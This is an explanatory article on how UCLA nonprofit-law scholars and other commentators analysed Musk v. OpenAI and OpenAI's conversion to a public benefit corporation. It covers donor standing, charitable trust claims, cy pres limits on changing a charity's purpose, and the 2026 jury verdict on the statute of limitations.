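# Nonprofit law scholars on Musk v. OpenAI and OpenAI's restructuring

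## What was the dispute, and which scholars analysed it?

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it tens of millions of dollars. In 2024 he filed *Musk v. Altman* against the organisation, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. OpenAI denied this and said that Musk wanted an advantage for xAI, the competing AI company he launched in 2023. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that there was no ruling on their merits.

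OpenAI was reorganising itself during the same two years, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were scrutinising the process. Both the suit and the reorganisation depended on charity law. Three scholars at UCLA's law school, Rose Chan Loui, Jill Horwitz and Ellen Aprill, had begun writing about OpenAI as a charity before Musk sued.

### How a charity differs from a company with owners

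The original OpenAI entity, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Like a commercial company, it has directors and officers and can hire staff, sign contracts and own subsidiaries. But it has no shareholders or other owners, so nobody can draw its surplus as a dividend, and its assets must serve the purposes stated in its charter. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, quote those purposes: "to provide for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The charter adds that the technology will benefit the public and that the corporation will seek to make it open source "when applicable".

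Directors of any corporation owe it a duty of care, which requires informed and prudent decisions, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put its interests ahead of their own. In a commercial company these duties largely benefit shareholders, but the three scholars explain that a charity's directors owe them to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes. A director of OpenAI, Inc. therefore has to consider whether a deal serves those purposes, not only whether it will please investors.

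A charity may merge, shrink or sell its assets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Shows Complexity of Navigating Nonprofit Conversions* (2024), it can never convert into something other than a charity, and it must receive fair market value for any assets it sells, meaning the price that a willing, informed buyer and seller would agree on. Headlines about OpenAI "converting" to a for-profit can mislead, because the entity that changed its legal form in 2025 was a subsidiary, and the charity still exists.

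A shareholder who thinks that directors are looting a company can sue them, vote them out or sell. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are the public at large, which in OpenAI's case means everybody, so no one has a distinct personal stake. State law therefore makes the attorney general responsible for holding a charity's directors to account. The attorney general represents the public's interest in charitable assets and can take directors to court. OpenAI answers to Delaware's attorney general because it is incorporated there, and to California's because it operates from there. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, separately enforces the conditions of tax exemption.

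To sue, a private person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim. Experts doubted from the start that Musk had standing, according to ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

### From research laboratory to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founding announcement (2015) described a non-profit research company, free of any need to generate a financial return, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. Its funders committed $1 billion, but by OpenAI's own count (2024) the nonprofit raised only $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts from cloud companies. The figure given at trial for Musk's gifts was $38 million, and earlier accounts put them at up to $44 million, both consistent with OpenAI's count.

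Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Shortly before, he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit arm or by merging it into his car company, Tesla, but his co-founders refused.

A year later OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, saying it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Investors and employees could hold stakes in this partnership, but their returns were capped. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

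The nonprofit's board also controlled the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in it at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions on payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements that had a large purple warning box at the front, and accepted that the mission came first even if they lost their whole stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and its total investment reached $13 billion by 2023.

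In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. Employees threatened a mass resignation, and investors pressed for his return. Within days the board reinstated him, and several of its members resigned.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted ordinary shares. It also complained that the existing structure kept the board from directly considering the interests of the people financing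 the mission, though charity lawyers would say the structure was meant to do that.

OpenAI (2025) dropped the plan after four months, announcing in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* pointed out that either attorney general could have blocked the earlier plan. The reversal was only partial. In the same announcement, Altman told employees that the caps on profits would be removed and that everyone would hold ordinary stock. Chan Loui told ProMarket that a nonprofit with a minority of the shares would need outsize voting rights, and asked who would choose the directors of each entity.

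In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced on 28 October that the recapitalisation was complete. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at closing the Foundation held 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors and can replace them at any time, which on paper answers part of Chan Loui's question.

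### The lawsuit up to trial

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in state court in San Francisco. He dropped that case and filed a new one on 5 August 2024 in the federal court for Northern California, where it went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. In November he added Microsoft and the investor Reid Hoffman as defendants, as Law360 reported, and asked the court to block the restructuring while the case was pending. At a hearing in February 2025, the judge called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch. OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of bad-faith tactics meant to slow the company down.

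The November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, ranging from fraud and breach of contract to racketeering. Some came from Musk's co-plaintiffs, xAI and former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) dismissed some of the claims on the defendants' motions and let others proceed. Days before trial, Musk dropped his remaining fraud claims, and Fortune (2026) reported that the case was down to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

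The Mendocino Voice (2026) explained the charitable trust claim as an allegation that OpenAI's leaders had violated the organisation's charter to benefit humanity, and the unjust enrichment claim as an allegation that they had received money or property they had no right to and should not keep. Microsoft was accused of aiding the breach. Dropping the fraud allegation made tactical sense because a fraud case would have depended on whether anyone had really fooled such a sophisticated donor. A charitable trust case focuses on the defendants' conduct and suits a plaintiff who presents himself as acting for the public.

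Jury selection took place in Oakland on 27 April 2026. The nine jurors sat only for the first phase, on liability, and their verdict was advisory. Gonzalez Rogers could depart from it but had said she would probably follow it. Musk wanted as much as $134 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the 2025 recapitalisation undone. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) reports the closing arguments of 14 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the $38 million had created a charitable trust and that the turn to profit breached it. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, answered that no testimony or document showed any restriction on the gifts, and that Musk had himself joined many discussions about creating a for-profit arm.

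### The scholars and their writings

Chan Loui is the founding executive director of UCLA's Lowell Milken Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits, which opened in October 2023. She previously practised law, most recently at a firm that specialises in nonprofits. Horwitz, the centre's founding faculty director, is now an emerita professor at UCLA School of Law and holds a chair at Northwestern Pritzker School of Law. She led the American Law Institute's first Restatement of the law of charitable nonprofits, a systematic statement of legal rules written for judges and lawyers. Since the 1990s, she has also studied what happens when nonprofit hospitals become for-profit. Aprill, a tax scholar, is the centre's senior scholar in residence and an emerita professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles.

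Little of what the three have produced on OpenAI is scholarship in the strict sense. The main piece is their joint paper "Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries: The Saga of OpenAI", which *Tax Notes Federal* published as a "viewpoint" on 8 January 2024, seven weeks before Musk first sued. In a later paper, *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Aprill concludes that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity and so is not subject to the stricter tax rules for private foundations.

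Their opinion pieces include a joint article in *The Conversation* in November 2024, a Bloomberg Law op-ed by Chan Loui and Horwitz in February 2025, and Chan Loui's ProMarket article on nonprofit purpose in April 2025. Much of the rest consists of Chan Loui's long interviews on the podcasts *80,000 Hours* and *Capitalisn't*, and dozens of comments to reporters. The centre's *Scholarship* page lists articles, op-eds and podcasts together, but a comment to a newspaper on the day of an announcement deserves less weight than a fully argued paper, even when both come from the same person.

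Corporate-law scholars instead treated OpenAI as an unusual kind of company. Eldar and Orberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, study nonprofits that control businesses generally, while *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) examines OpenAI alongside its rival Anthropic.

### Could the nonprofit control the business?

"Board Control" covers OpenAI's structure at the end of 2023. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz set out the argument again that March in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, on a Columbia Law School blog. The nonprofit owned and controlled OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that mattered only because it was the general partner of OpenAI LP, the capped-profit partnership, and the manager of OpenAI LLC, a subsidiary in which the partnership held a majority interest and Microsoft a minority. The nonprofit's board controlled this small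 company and, through it, everything beneath it. The partnership agreement also committed the business to the nonprofit's purposes, and OpenAI LLC's operating agreement told investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The three scholars do not object to how this arrangement was drafted, but they have doubts about the people inside it. Legal control protects the charity only if directors use it for that purpose, and almost everyone around the directors stood to gain from profit. Nearly all the employees threatened to quit unless Altman returned, but many of them stood to make money from a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, and outside investors had similar incentives. The scholars think the directors who dismissed Altman were acting responsibly if, as it seemed, they could no longer tell whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purposes. A reconstituted board might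 decide to dissolve the charity or rewrite its purposes. State law typically requires notice to regulators before either step, but the regulators have depleted budgets, and the scholars say protecting the charitable interest would be "a heroic task".

Benjamin Leff (2024), another scholar of nonprofit law, drew a more positive lesson from the same week in a ProMarket article written after Musk's first suit. He relied on two federal tax rules. *Private inurement* occurs when insiders use their influence over a charity to take an excessive benefit. The IRS can impose severe penalties on the insider and on directors who knowingly approved the benefit. *Private benefit* is an excessive benefit to outsiders, and a charity can lose its tax exemption over it, but only if it is substantial. Altman counts as an insider because he is chief executive and a director, while Microsoft is an outsider whose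 profits are covered only by the laxer private benefit rule.

The IRS applies the private benefit rule to joint ventures between charities and businesses through a control test, which grew out of hospital deals in the 1990s. If the charity has sufficient control of the venture, the IRS presumes that the venture serves charitable purposes. OpenAI's lawyers built the structure to pass that test. Leff thinks the clearest evidence that it passed is that independent directors had the authority to remove Altman over Microsoft's obvious objection.

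Leff acknowledges that the test may put too much weight on who sits on the board and too little on who has the power, since the directors reversed their decision almost immediately and then resigned. He adds that they may simply have changed their minds. He still thinks the best structure available is a tax-exempt parent led by disinterested directors, though he thinks the IRS or a state attorney general might properly look into inurement.

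The two accounts hardly conflict on the legality of the 2023 structure, but they disagree about how reassuring that legality is, and the evidence favours the doubters. The board could dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last a week. Unless it changed its mind, as Leff suggests, it had little more than formal authority, and the threatened walkout makes it hard to accept a change of mind as the whole explanation. The Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita went further than any of these scholars. According to ProMarket's summary, he said that no governance mechanism can keep a firm to its declared social purpose.

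The control test could not decide Musk's case because it is part of federal tax law, which only the IRS can enforce, and Musk sued under state law. Leff expected the state-law suit to fail. Musk believed that open-source release was essential to OpenAI's mission. Leff replied that a founder who wants to bind future directors on such a decision must write the restriction into the founding documents, and the charter's phrase "when applicable" gives the directors broad discretion.

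## Could a donor like Musk sue, and did his gifts create a charitable trust?

A donor who gives money to a charity usually has no further say over it. The money belongs to the charity, and the attorney general polices its use. In California, only the attorney general could once enforce a charitable trust. Gonzalez Rogers traced how that changed in her January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). In *Holt*, a 1964 case, the state's supreme court allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charity, such as its trustees, but still wanted to spare charities "harassing litigation" from the general public.

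A donor can keep some ability to sue by making a restricted gift, meaning a donation with enforceable limits on its use. In 2005 a California appeal court let one such donor sue the UCLA Foundation. The donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery, on terms that would move the gift to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions. UCLA took the money and never hired anyone qualified to fill the chair. Much of the argument over Musk was about how closely he resembled that donor.

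### Musk and the California list

Section 5142(a) of California's Corporations Code lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust. Chan Loui went through the list in *Emergency pod*, a March 2025 episode of 80,000 Hours' podcast about the lawsuit.

The corporation, its members, its officers and directors, and the attorney general may sue. Musk fit none of these categories. OpenAI was the defendant, and Musk was no longer a member and had left the board in 2018. Gonzalez Rogers held that past membership is not enough when she rejected a separate claim of self-dealing, under a statute with a similar list of who may sue.

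The remaining category was people with a reversionary, contractual or property interest in the charitable assets. A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if the conditions of the gift are broken, and Chan Loui said Musk had nothing in writing that gave him one. He could hardly claim a property interest in the money, because he had given it away. His best hope was to show that he had a contract, and his evidence for one was a collection of emails. Chan Loui described them as "definitely not the typical grant agreement", which would set out what the donor expects and what happens if the charity does something else.

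### The toss-up of March 2025

Musk first tested this evidence when he asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion while the case was pending. To get one, a plaintiff must normally show that he will probably win, that he will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of fairness (the "equities") favours him, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. Gonzalez Rogers, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, refused his request on 4 March 2025 in the *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025).

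The judge noted that there was no contract or gift document with terms. In June 2015 Altman had described to Musk a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk had replied, "Agree on all." In September 2017, during the founders' quarrel over structure, Musk told the others to go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop paying without a firm commitment. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But there was also evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called his chance of success "a toss-up", which is too low for an injunction.

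The 2017 exchange is the most striking of these emails, but it came late. Musk made his $5 million quarterly payments in 2016 and 2017 and then stopped. His later gifts, roughly a quarter of the $38 million, were mostly office rent. An assurance from September 2017 might confirm an earlier understanding, but it could not have set the terms of gifts he had already made.

But in the same order, the judge wrote that if a trust did exist, the equities "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs", because Altman and Brockman had disavowed any intention of using OpenAI to enrich themselves. She offered to hold an expedited trial on the question that autumn.

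The toss-up in Gonzalez Rogers's order was about whether Musk would win, not whether he had standing. In a footnote, she found his standing "sufficient as a settlor", a settlor being the person who creates a trust. In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, Lovely, the journalist behind the newsletter Obsolete, took the toss-up to be about standing, and Chan Loui accepted a similar reading from her interviewer. The two questions are easy to confuse because Musk could be a settlor only if there was a trust, which the parties disputed.

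More importantly, Chan Loui pointed out that although OpenAI was not set up as a charitable trust in the strict sense, California law treats a nonprofit's charitable assets as held in charitable trust. She saw "really no question" that OpenAI had such assets. OpenAI's commitment to the public made them charitable, regardless of what Musk expected when he donated. His emails therefore affected only whether he could enforce the public's claim on those assets. Even if the emails proved worthless, the claim would be just as strong, and the attorney general could enforce it.

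She also thought the judge had made too much of tax. Musk's lawyers argued that donors should not get a deduction for gifts to a nonprofit that then puts the money into a for-profit, and Gonzalez Rogers agreed that this would cause "significant and irreparable harm". Chan Loui found the argument odd coming from Musk, who had received the deduction, and said that only the IRS can take a position on it. For a charity, the larger benefit of tax exemption is paying no tax on its income. But OpenAI had been short of cash and, as far as she knew, had little income to shelter, while its for-profit subsidiary would owe tax on whatever ChatGPT earned. The judge still had a point, because deductions cost the public money, but that doesn't seem to make Musk the right person to complain.

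Other law professors read the order in different ways. Michael Dorff, who runs UCLA's Lowell Milken Institute for Business Law and Policy, told Lovely it was "a big win for Musk", because a pending trial would make it hard for OpenAI to move quickly. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish converting within two years. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

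Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School, interviewed for *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025), was more sceptical. She said that a donor without a binding contract cannot control a nonprofit's choice to convert, and compared Musk to a parent who has no power to decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. She also asked whether Altman's enthusiastic reply in 2017 was a real promise or an illusory one.

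Dorff and Tewari could both be right, because Dorff was talking about bargaining power and Tewari about legal rights. The pending trial did not stop the 2025 recapitalisation, though by then OpenAI had abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. Tewari's test was stricter than the one the judge later applied. A charitable trust requires property, a charitable purpose and a sign that the settlor intended to create a trust, and it can exist without a contract.

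### Two routes that do not depend on a gift

If Musk was the wrong plaintiff, somebody else might have been the right one. Chan Loui described two possibilities to 80,000 Hours.

An attorney general can appoint a relator, a private party who sues in the state's name and under its supervision. The relator brings its own lawyers, so the case can go ahead even if a thinly staffed attorney general's office might not be able to afford it. Chan Loui said that attorneys general very rarely agree to this. The California examples she knew of were mostly disputes over who was entitled to hold a government office, and she had not really seen a relator used in a charity case. Musk and Zilis asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for relator status. He had not replied by March 2025, and his office later declined to join the suit.

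The second route goes through the court. A judge can allow a special interest party to enforce a charity's purposes if four conditions hold:

- The attorney general is not exercising his or her authority, for example for lack of money or staff.
- The charitable assets would otherwise go unprotected.
- The alleged misconduct is serious.
- The remedy sought is an appropriate way to enforce the charity's purposes.

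Chan Loui had in mind a foundation concerned with the safe development of AI, which could have argued for the charity while Musk stayed in the case. She thought a judge could allow this even over an attorney general's objection, if the office was holding back for political reasons.

Courts do not often use this power either, in large part because the first condition is hard to meet. An attorney general who is investigating or negotiating in private is hard to describe as inactive. Both attorneys general were talking to OpenAI by the spring of 2025, so an outsider would have had to persuade a federal judge that they were failing to do their jobs despite those talks.

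### The ruling that sent the case to trial

OpenAI tried again to end the case before trial by asking for summary judgment, which a court grants when the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 15 January 2026. Her order, published by FindLaw, contains the fullest judicial discussion of Musk's standing.

OpenAI argued that a settlor cannot enforce the trust he created. The second Restatement of Trusts, published in 1959, expressly ruled out such suits, but the third Restatement added settlors to the list of people who may sue in 2012. OpenAI said California had never adopted the change. The judge replied that California courts routinely look to the updated version, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring them to adopt it phrase by phrase. She concluded that Musk could sue as a settlor, and also because a settlor has a special interest in seeing the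 trust's purpose carried out.

The judge found that Musk also qualified under section 5142(a), citing his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". A quasi-contract is an obligation a court imposes to stop one side from keeping an unfair gain, even if the two sides never made a contract. OpenAI objected that a California statute should not govern the internal affairs of a Delaware corporation. The judge answered that OpenAI had gathered its charitable assets in California and ran its business there.

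OpenAI also argued that Musk could not sue because he had not given it the money directly. He first gave through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes the tax deduction immediately and gives up ownership of the money, keeping only the right to advise where it goes. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert*, a case in which a donor sued Charles Schwab over the fees on his fund and lost. Gonzalez Rogers thought the comparison went too far, because Pinkert was suing the fund, whereas Musk was suing the charity that had received the money on his advice. She added that a ruling for OpenAI would make a large share of charitable trusts unenforceable.

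This ruling was generous to donors, and parts of it are open to question. The judge pointed out that the gift in the UCLA case would have passed to another medical school, not back to the donor, so a donor can have standing without a reversionary interest. That fairly answers OpenAI's claim that Musk needed one. But the UCLA donor had specified what the money was for and where it would go if UCLA failed, and Musk had specified neither.

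OpenAI's second argument was about those terms. Under the third Restatement, an outright gift for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, but a gift for a specific purpose does. OpenAI said Musk had made an outright gift. Musk said he had attached two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers left that dispute for trial, but she rejected the idea that a donor's conditions must go beyond what the charity already does. She reasoned that a gift to a research hospital for medical research can create a trust, even though research is already part of the hospital's purpose.

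The hospital example is weaker than it looks because a donor who funds medical research picks one of several things a hospital might spend money on, whereas Musk's alleged conditions described OpenAI as a whole. If a donor could create a trust just by wanting a charity to stay as it is, almost any donor could claim to have created one, and the rule that general gifts do not create trusts would have little effect. Musk's lawyers argued that the rule applies to donors from the public, not to founders. The judge called the argument "novel, and unsupported" and said she did not need to decide it.

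Musk's evidence improved somewhat at trial. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes text messages from 2015 in which Altman asked for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" and that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. This exchange at least came before his donations, but it also shows that Musk knew terms mattered and did not write any down. OpenAI disclosed no agreement with him in its 2016 application for tax exemption.

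The most damaging document for the defendants was a private journal that Brockman kept in 2017. He wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI replied in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk had cherry-picked the entries. In its timeline, OpenAI (2024) said that Musk had agreed in the summer of 2017 that a for-profit was the next step. The journal is good evidence that Brockman doubted his own assurances, but much weaker evidence of what terms, if any, came with the gifts. Those doubts would have mattered a great deal to a fraud claim, which Musk had dropped by the time the jury sat.

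### A verdict about timing

The jury did not decide any of these questions. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had brought both remaining claims too late. The statute of limitations for breach of charitable trust was three years, and Musk sued on 5 August 2024. Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, report that the jury found he had known about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own. She dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft, and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding.

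On timing, Musk argued that OpenAI changed gradually and that he understood what had happened only with Microsoft's $10 billion deal, which OpenAI announced in January 2023. His argument had some support. After creating its for-profit arm in 2019, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. There was no evidence that Altman had told Musk about this move or explained the profit cap, which exceeded $250 billion.

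But Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. After the press covered the announcement, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. In September 2020, eleven months before the cut-off, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which suggests he was already suspicious.

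The lawyers disagreed about what the verdict decided. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, calling the decision "a substantive one". Musk's lawyer, Molo, called the limitations defence technical and stressed that the jury made no finding on breach. Savitt has a point, since the jury did decide a contested fact about what Musk knew. But he went too far in adding that the jurors had found OpenAI to be a "mission-driven organization". The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) noted that the verdict form shows answers only to the limitations questions.

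The trial did not settle whether Musk's gifts created a trust or whether anyone breached it. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026) describe the verdict as being about timing, not purpose, and they think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to police nonprofits. The statute of limitations strengthens their point, because a donor close enough to a charity to gather evidence against it is likely to have noticed the change early, and the limitations period starts when he notices. Musk had to show both that he was close enough to OpenAI to have set terms for it and that he had failed for years to notice what it was doing.

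The Philanthropy Roundtable is a donors' group that promotes state legislation to give donors standing. In *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy*, it regretted that the case did not resolve Musk's theory of a "founding agreement", a contract among individuals to create a nonprofit. Donors who sue over their intentions normally rely on a gift agreement with the charity itself, so a win for Musk might have given them another way to sue. But this trial was unlikely to establish one, because Musk had dropped his implied contract claim in October 2025 to pursue unjust enrichment, and the alleged agreement remained only as background to that claim.

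Musk's one lasting gain is the January ruling on standing. The gain is modest because a federal trial judge's reading of California law does not bind California's courts, though lawyers for other donors will cite it.

### The appeal, and the trouble with unwinding

Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to avoid "a precedent to loot charities". Murray and Andhov expected a narrow question to decide any appeal, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have understood that OpenAI had changed. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and this finding came from a unanimous jury, and the judge agreed with it.

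If an appeal succeeded, a court would also have to consider again what it could still do. Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours in March 2025 that the argument for an early injunction was that "you don't want to have to unwind this whole thing". She thought the offer of a trial that autumn was a creative way round this problem, but the trial did not start until six months after the recapitalisation had closed. In 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had seen "no inequity" in an order to preserve OpenAI's existing structure. By the time of the trial, Musk wanted her to undo a new structure in which employees and outside investors already held shares.

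The parties did not get far in arguing whether she should. She had begun hearing evidence on remedies without the jury, and Musk's first witness had testified for about an hour when the clerk announced that there was a verdict. By then OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would bring in many new owners who would be affected if a court later had to reverse a transaction.

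## Could the nonprofit change its purpose, and what was it owed?

Chan Loui and Horwitz were more interested in what OpenAI had promised the public than in what it had promised Musk, which was the subject of his case. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business and become a grant-maker. Two months later, they argued in a Bloomberg Law op-ed, *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), that the law probably did not allow this.

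### Four grounds for changing a purpose

The purpose they quote replaced an earlier one. OpenAI's original charter was about providing for AI research and distributing the results. Chan Loui explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Capitalisn't*, that OpenAI rewrote it in about 2020, soon after creating the for-profit arm. The new purpose was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI also replaced its promise to seek to make the technology open source with a promise to seek to distribute it for the public benefit.

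When Chan Loui asked about the new wording, someone told her that it was deliberate, because there had been incidents in which people took risks and OpenAI wanted to bind itself to a fixed purpose.

A charity has some freedom to take up new work with new money, but stricter rules apply to assets it has already devoted to a purpose. To redirect those, the directors typically need a court's approval, and the attorney general takes part in the case. Under a doctrine called cy pres, the court considers a new purpose only if the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. The new purpose must be as near as possible to the old one.

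Trying to make AGI benefit humanity is neither illegal nor impossible. A purpose is wasteful when the charity has more assets than it needs to pursue it, but OpenAI complained that it had too little capital. That leaves impracticability, which Chan Loui and Horwitz describe as ill-defined and rarely applied. OpenAI would have to argue that investors would not supply enough money while the nonprofit stayed in control. The two scholars doubted that this would persuade a court, because the purpose is to protect humanity, not to win the race to AGI. Speaking to 80,000 Hours that same week, Chan Loui wondered whether OpenAI even recognised that it faced a legal hurdle.

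Even if a court had found the purpose impracticable, OpenAI's planned grants for health care, education and science would have had little to do with AGI, though they might do a lot of good. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Chan Loui for the podcast, compared the plan to a health charity taking up sport and then road repair. If the nonprofit could no longer steer an AI company, the smallest change would be to work on AI in some other way, and Chan Loui agreed. The charter allows support for educational and policy initiatives related to AGI, so some education grants could have qualified, but OpenAI had not limited its list to AI. This mismatch between the grants and the original purpose seems the hardest part of the scholars' argument to answer.

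### OpenAI's answer

According to Chan Loui in ProMarket, OpenAI's position was that it was changing its activities, not its purpose. The nonprofit would benefit humanity by spending its share of the profits on good works. If that is right, the cy pres test does not apply. Chan Loui thought the argument plausible for a charity with a general purpose, but OpenAI had given itself a specific one.

Chan Loui gave a fair account of a better version of the defence. OpenAI believes that AGI will benefit humanity, so building it first serves the nonprofit's purpose, and doing that takes more capital than investors will provide on the nonprofit's terms. Bethany McLean, the journalist who co-hosts *Capitalisn't*, made the related argument that if OpenAI shut down, its competitors would carry on and AGI would arrive anyway. A nonprofit whose laboratory has fallen behind also has little influence.

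McLean is right that influence depends on staying near the front, but that doesn't mean the purpose requires OpenAI to win. OpenAI has said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". In the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former employees told the two attorneys general that "building AGI is not its mission". Chan Loui cited the view of Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, that closing the company might even be the right way to serve this purpose.

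The economist Luigi Zingales, McLean's co-host, went further, reasoning that because investors could already earn up to 100 times their money, the nonprofit's control would cost them anything only when a profitable decision was bad for humanity, which is when the nonprofit is supposed to be in control. This argument is somewhat incomplete, because investors will also pay less for a company whose board might dismiss the chief executive without warning, even if the board never blocks a product.

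OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and left the nonprofit in control. By the spring of 2026, according to the financial news site Parameter, the company had completed a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion. Contrary to the earlier claim, nonprofit control evidently did not make it impracticable to raise capital. OpenAI could reply that investors had also disliked the profit caps, which it had removed by then. But the caps were a financial term, and OpenAI could remove them without giving the nonprofit a new purpose.

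Chan Loui's own argument is weakest where it treats control as part of the purpose. She wrote in ProMarket that the two were "uniquely and very specifically tied", and she told Obsolete that the conversion was a change of purpose and not just a new way of fulfilling the old one. Yet the purpose clause does not mention control of a company, and it expressly lets the nonprofit fund research instead of conducting it. The op-ed with Horwitz is more careful. It accepts that the nonprofit could pursue approximately the same purpose without being the parent company, on three conditions:

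- It must receive fair market value for its assets, including payment for the loss of control and a share in the enormous value OpenAI expects to create. It should also insist on enough liquid resources to operate.
- More than half of its directors must have no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners.
- Its new work should include monitoring, evaluating and reporting on AI companies, including OpenAI's own for-profit.

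The condition on directors would have been hard to meet. OpenAI counted directors as independent if they held no equity in the for-profit. But Obsolete reported in April 2025 that at least seven of the ten directors OpenAI listed as independent, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI.

### Whether to sell at all

Chan Loui and Horwitz first ask whether the nonprofit may give up its purpose, and only then consider price. Much of the public argument in early 2025 started with price. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that this was the wrong question, comparing it to asking in 1943 how much a nonprofit that exists to make nuclear technology benefit humanity should accept for a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project. Michael Dorff, Chan Loui's colleague at UCLA, said he could not see any sum that would let OpenAI's nonprofit pursue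 its mission better than control did.

Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless" in a November 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. She said the nonprofit was important because it was inside a company that was developing the technology. After a separation, she said, it would give out grants like any corporate foundation, without an insider's advantage.

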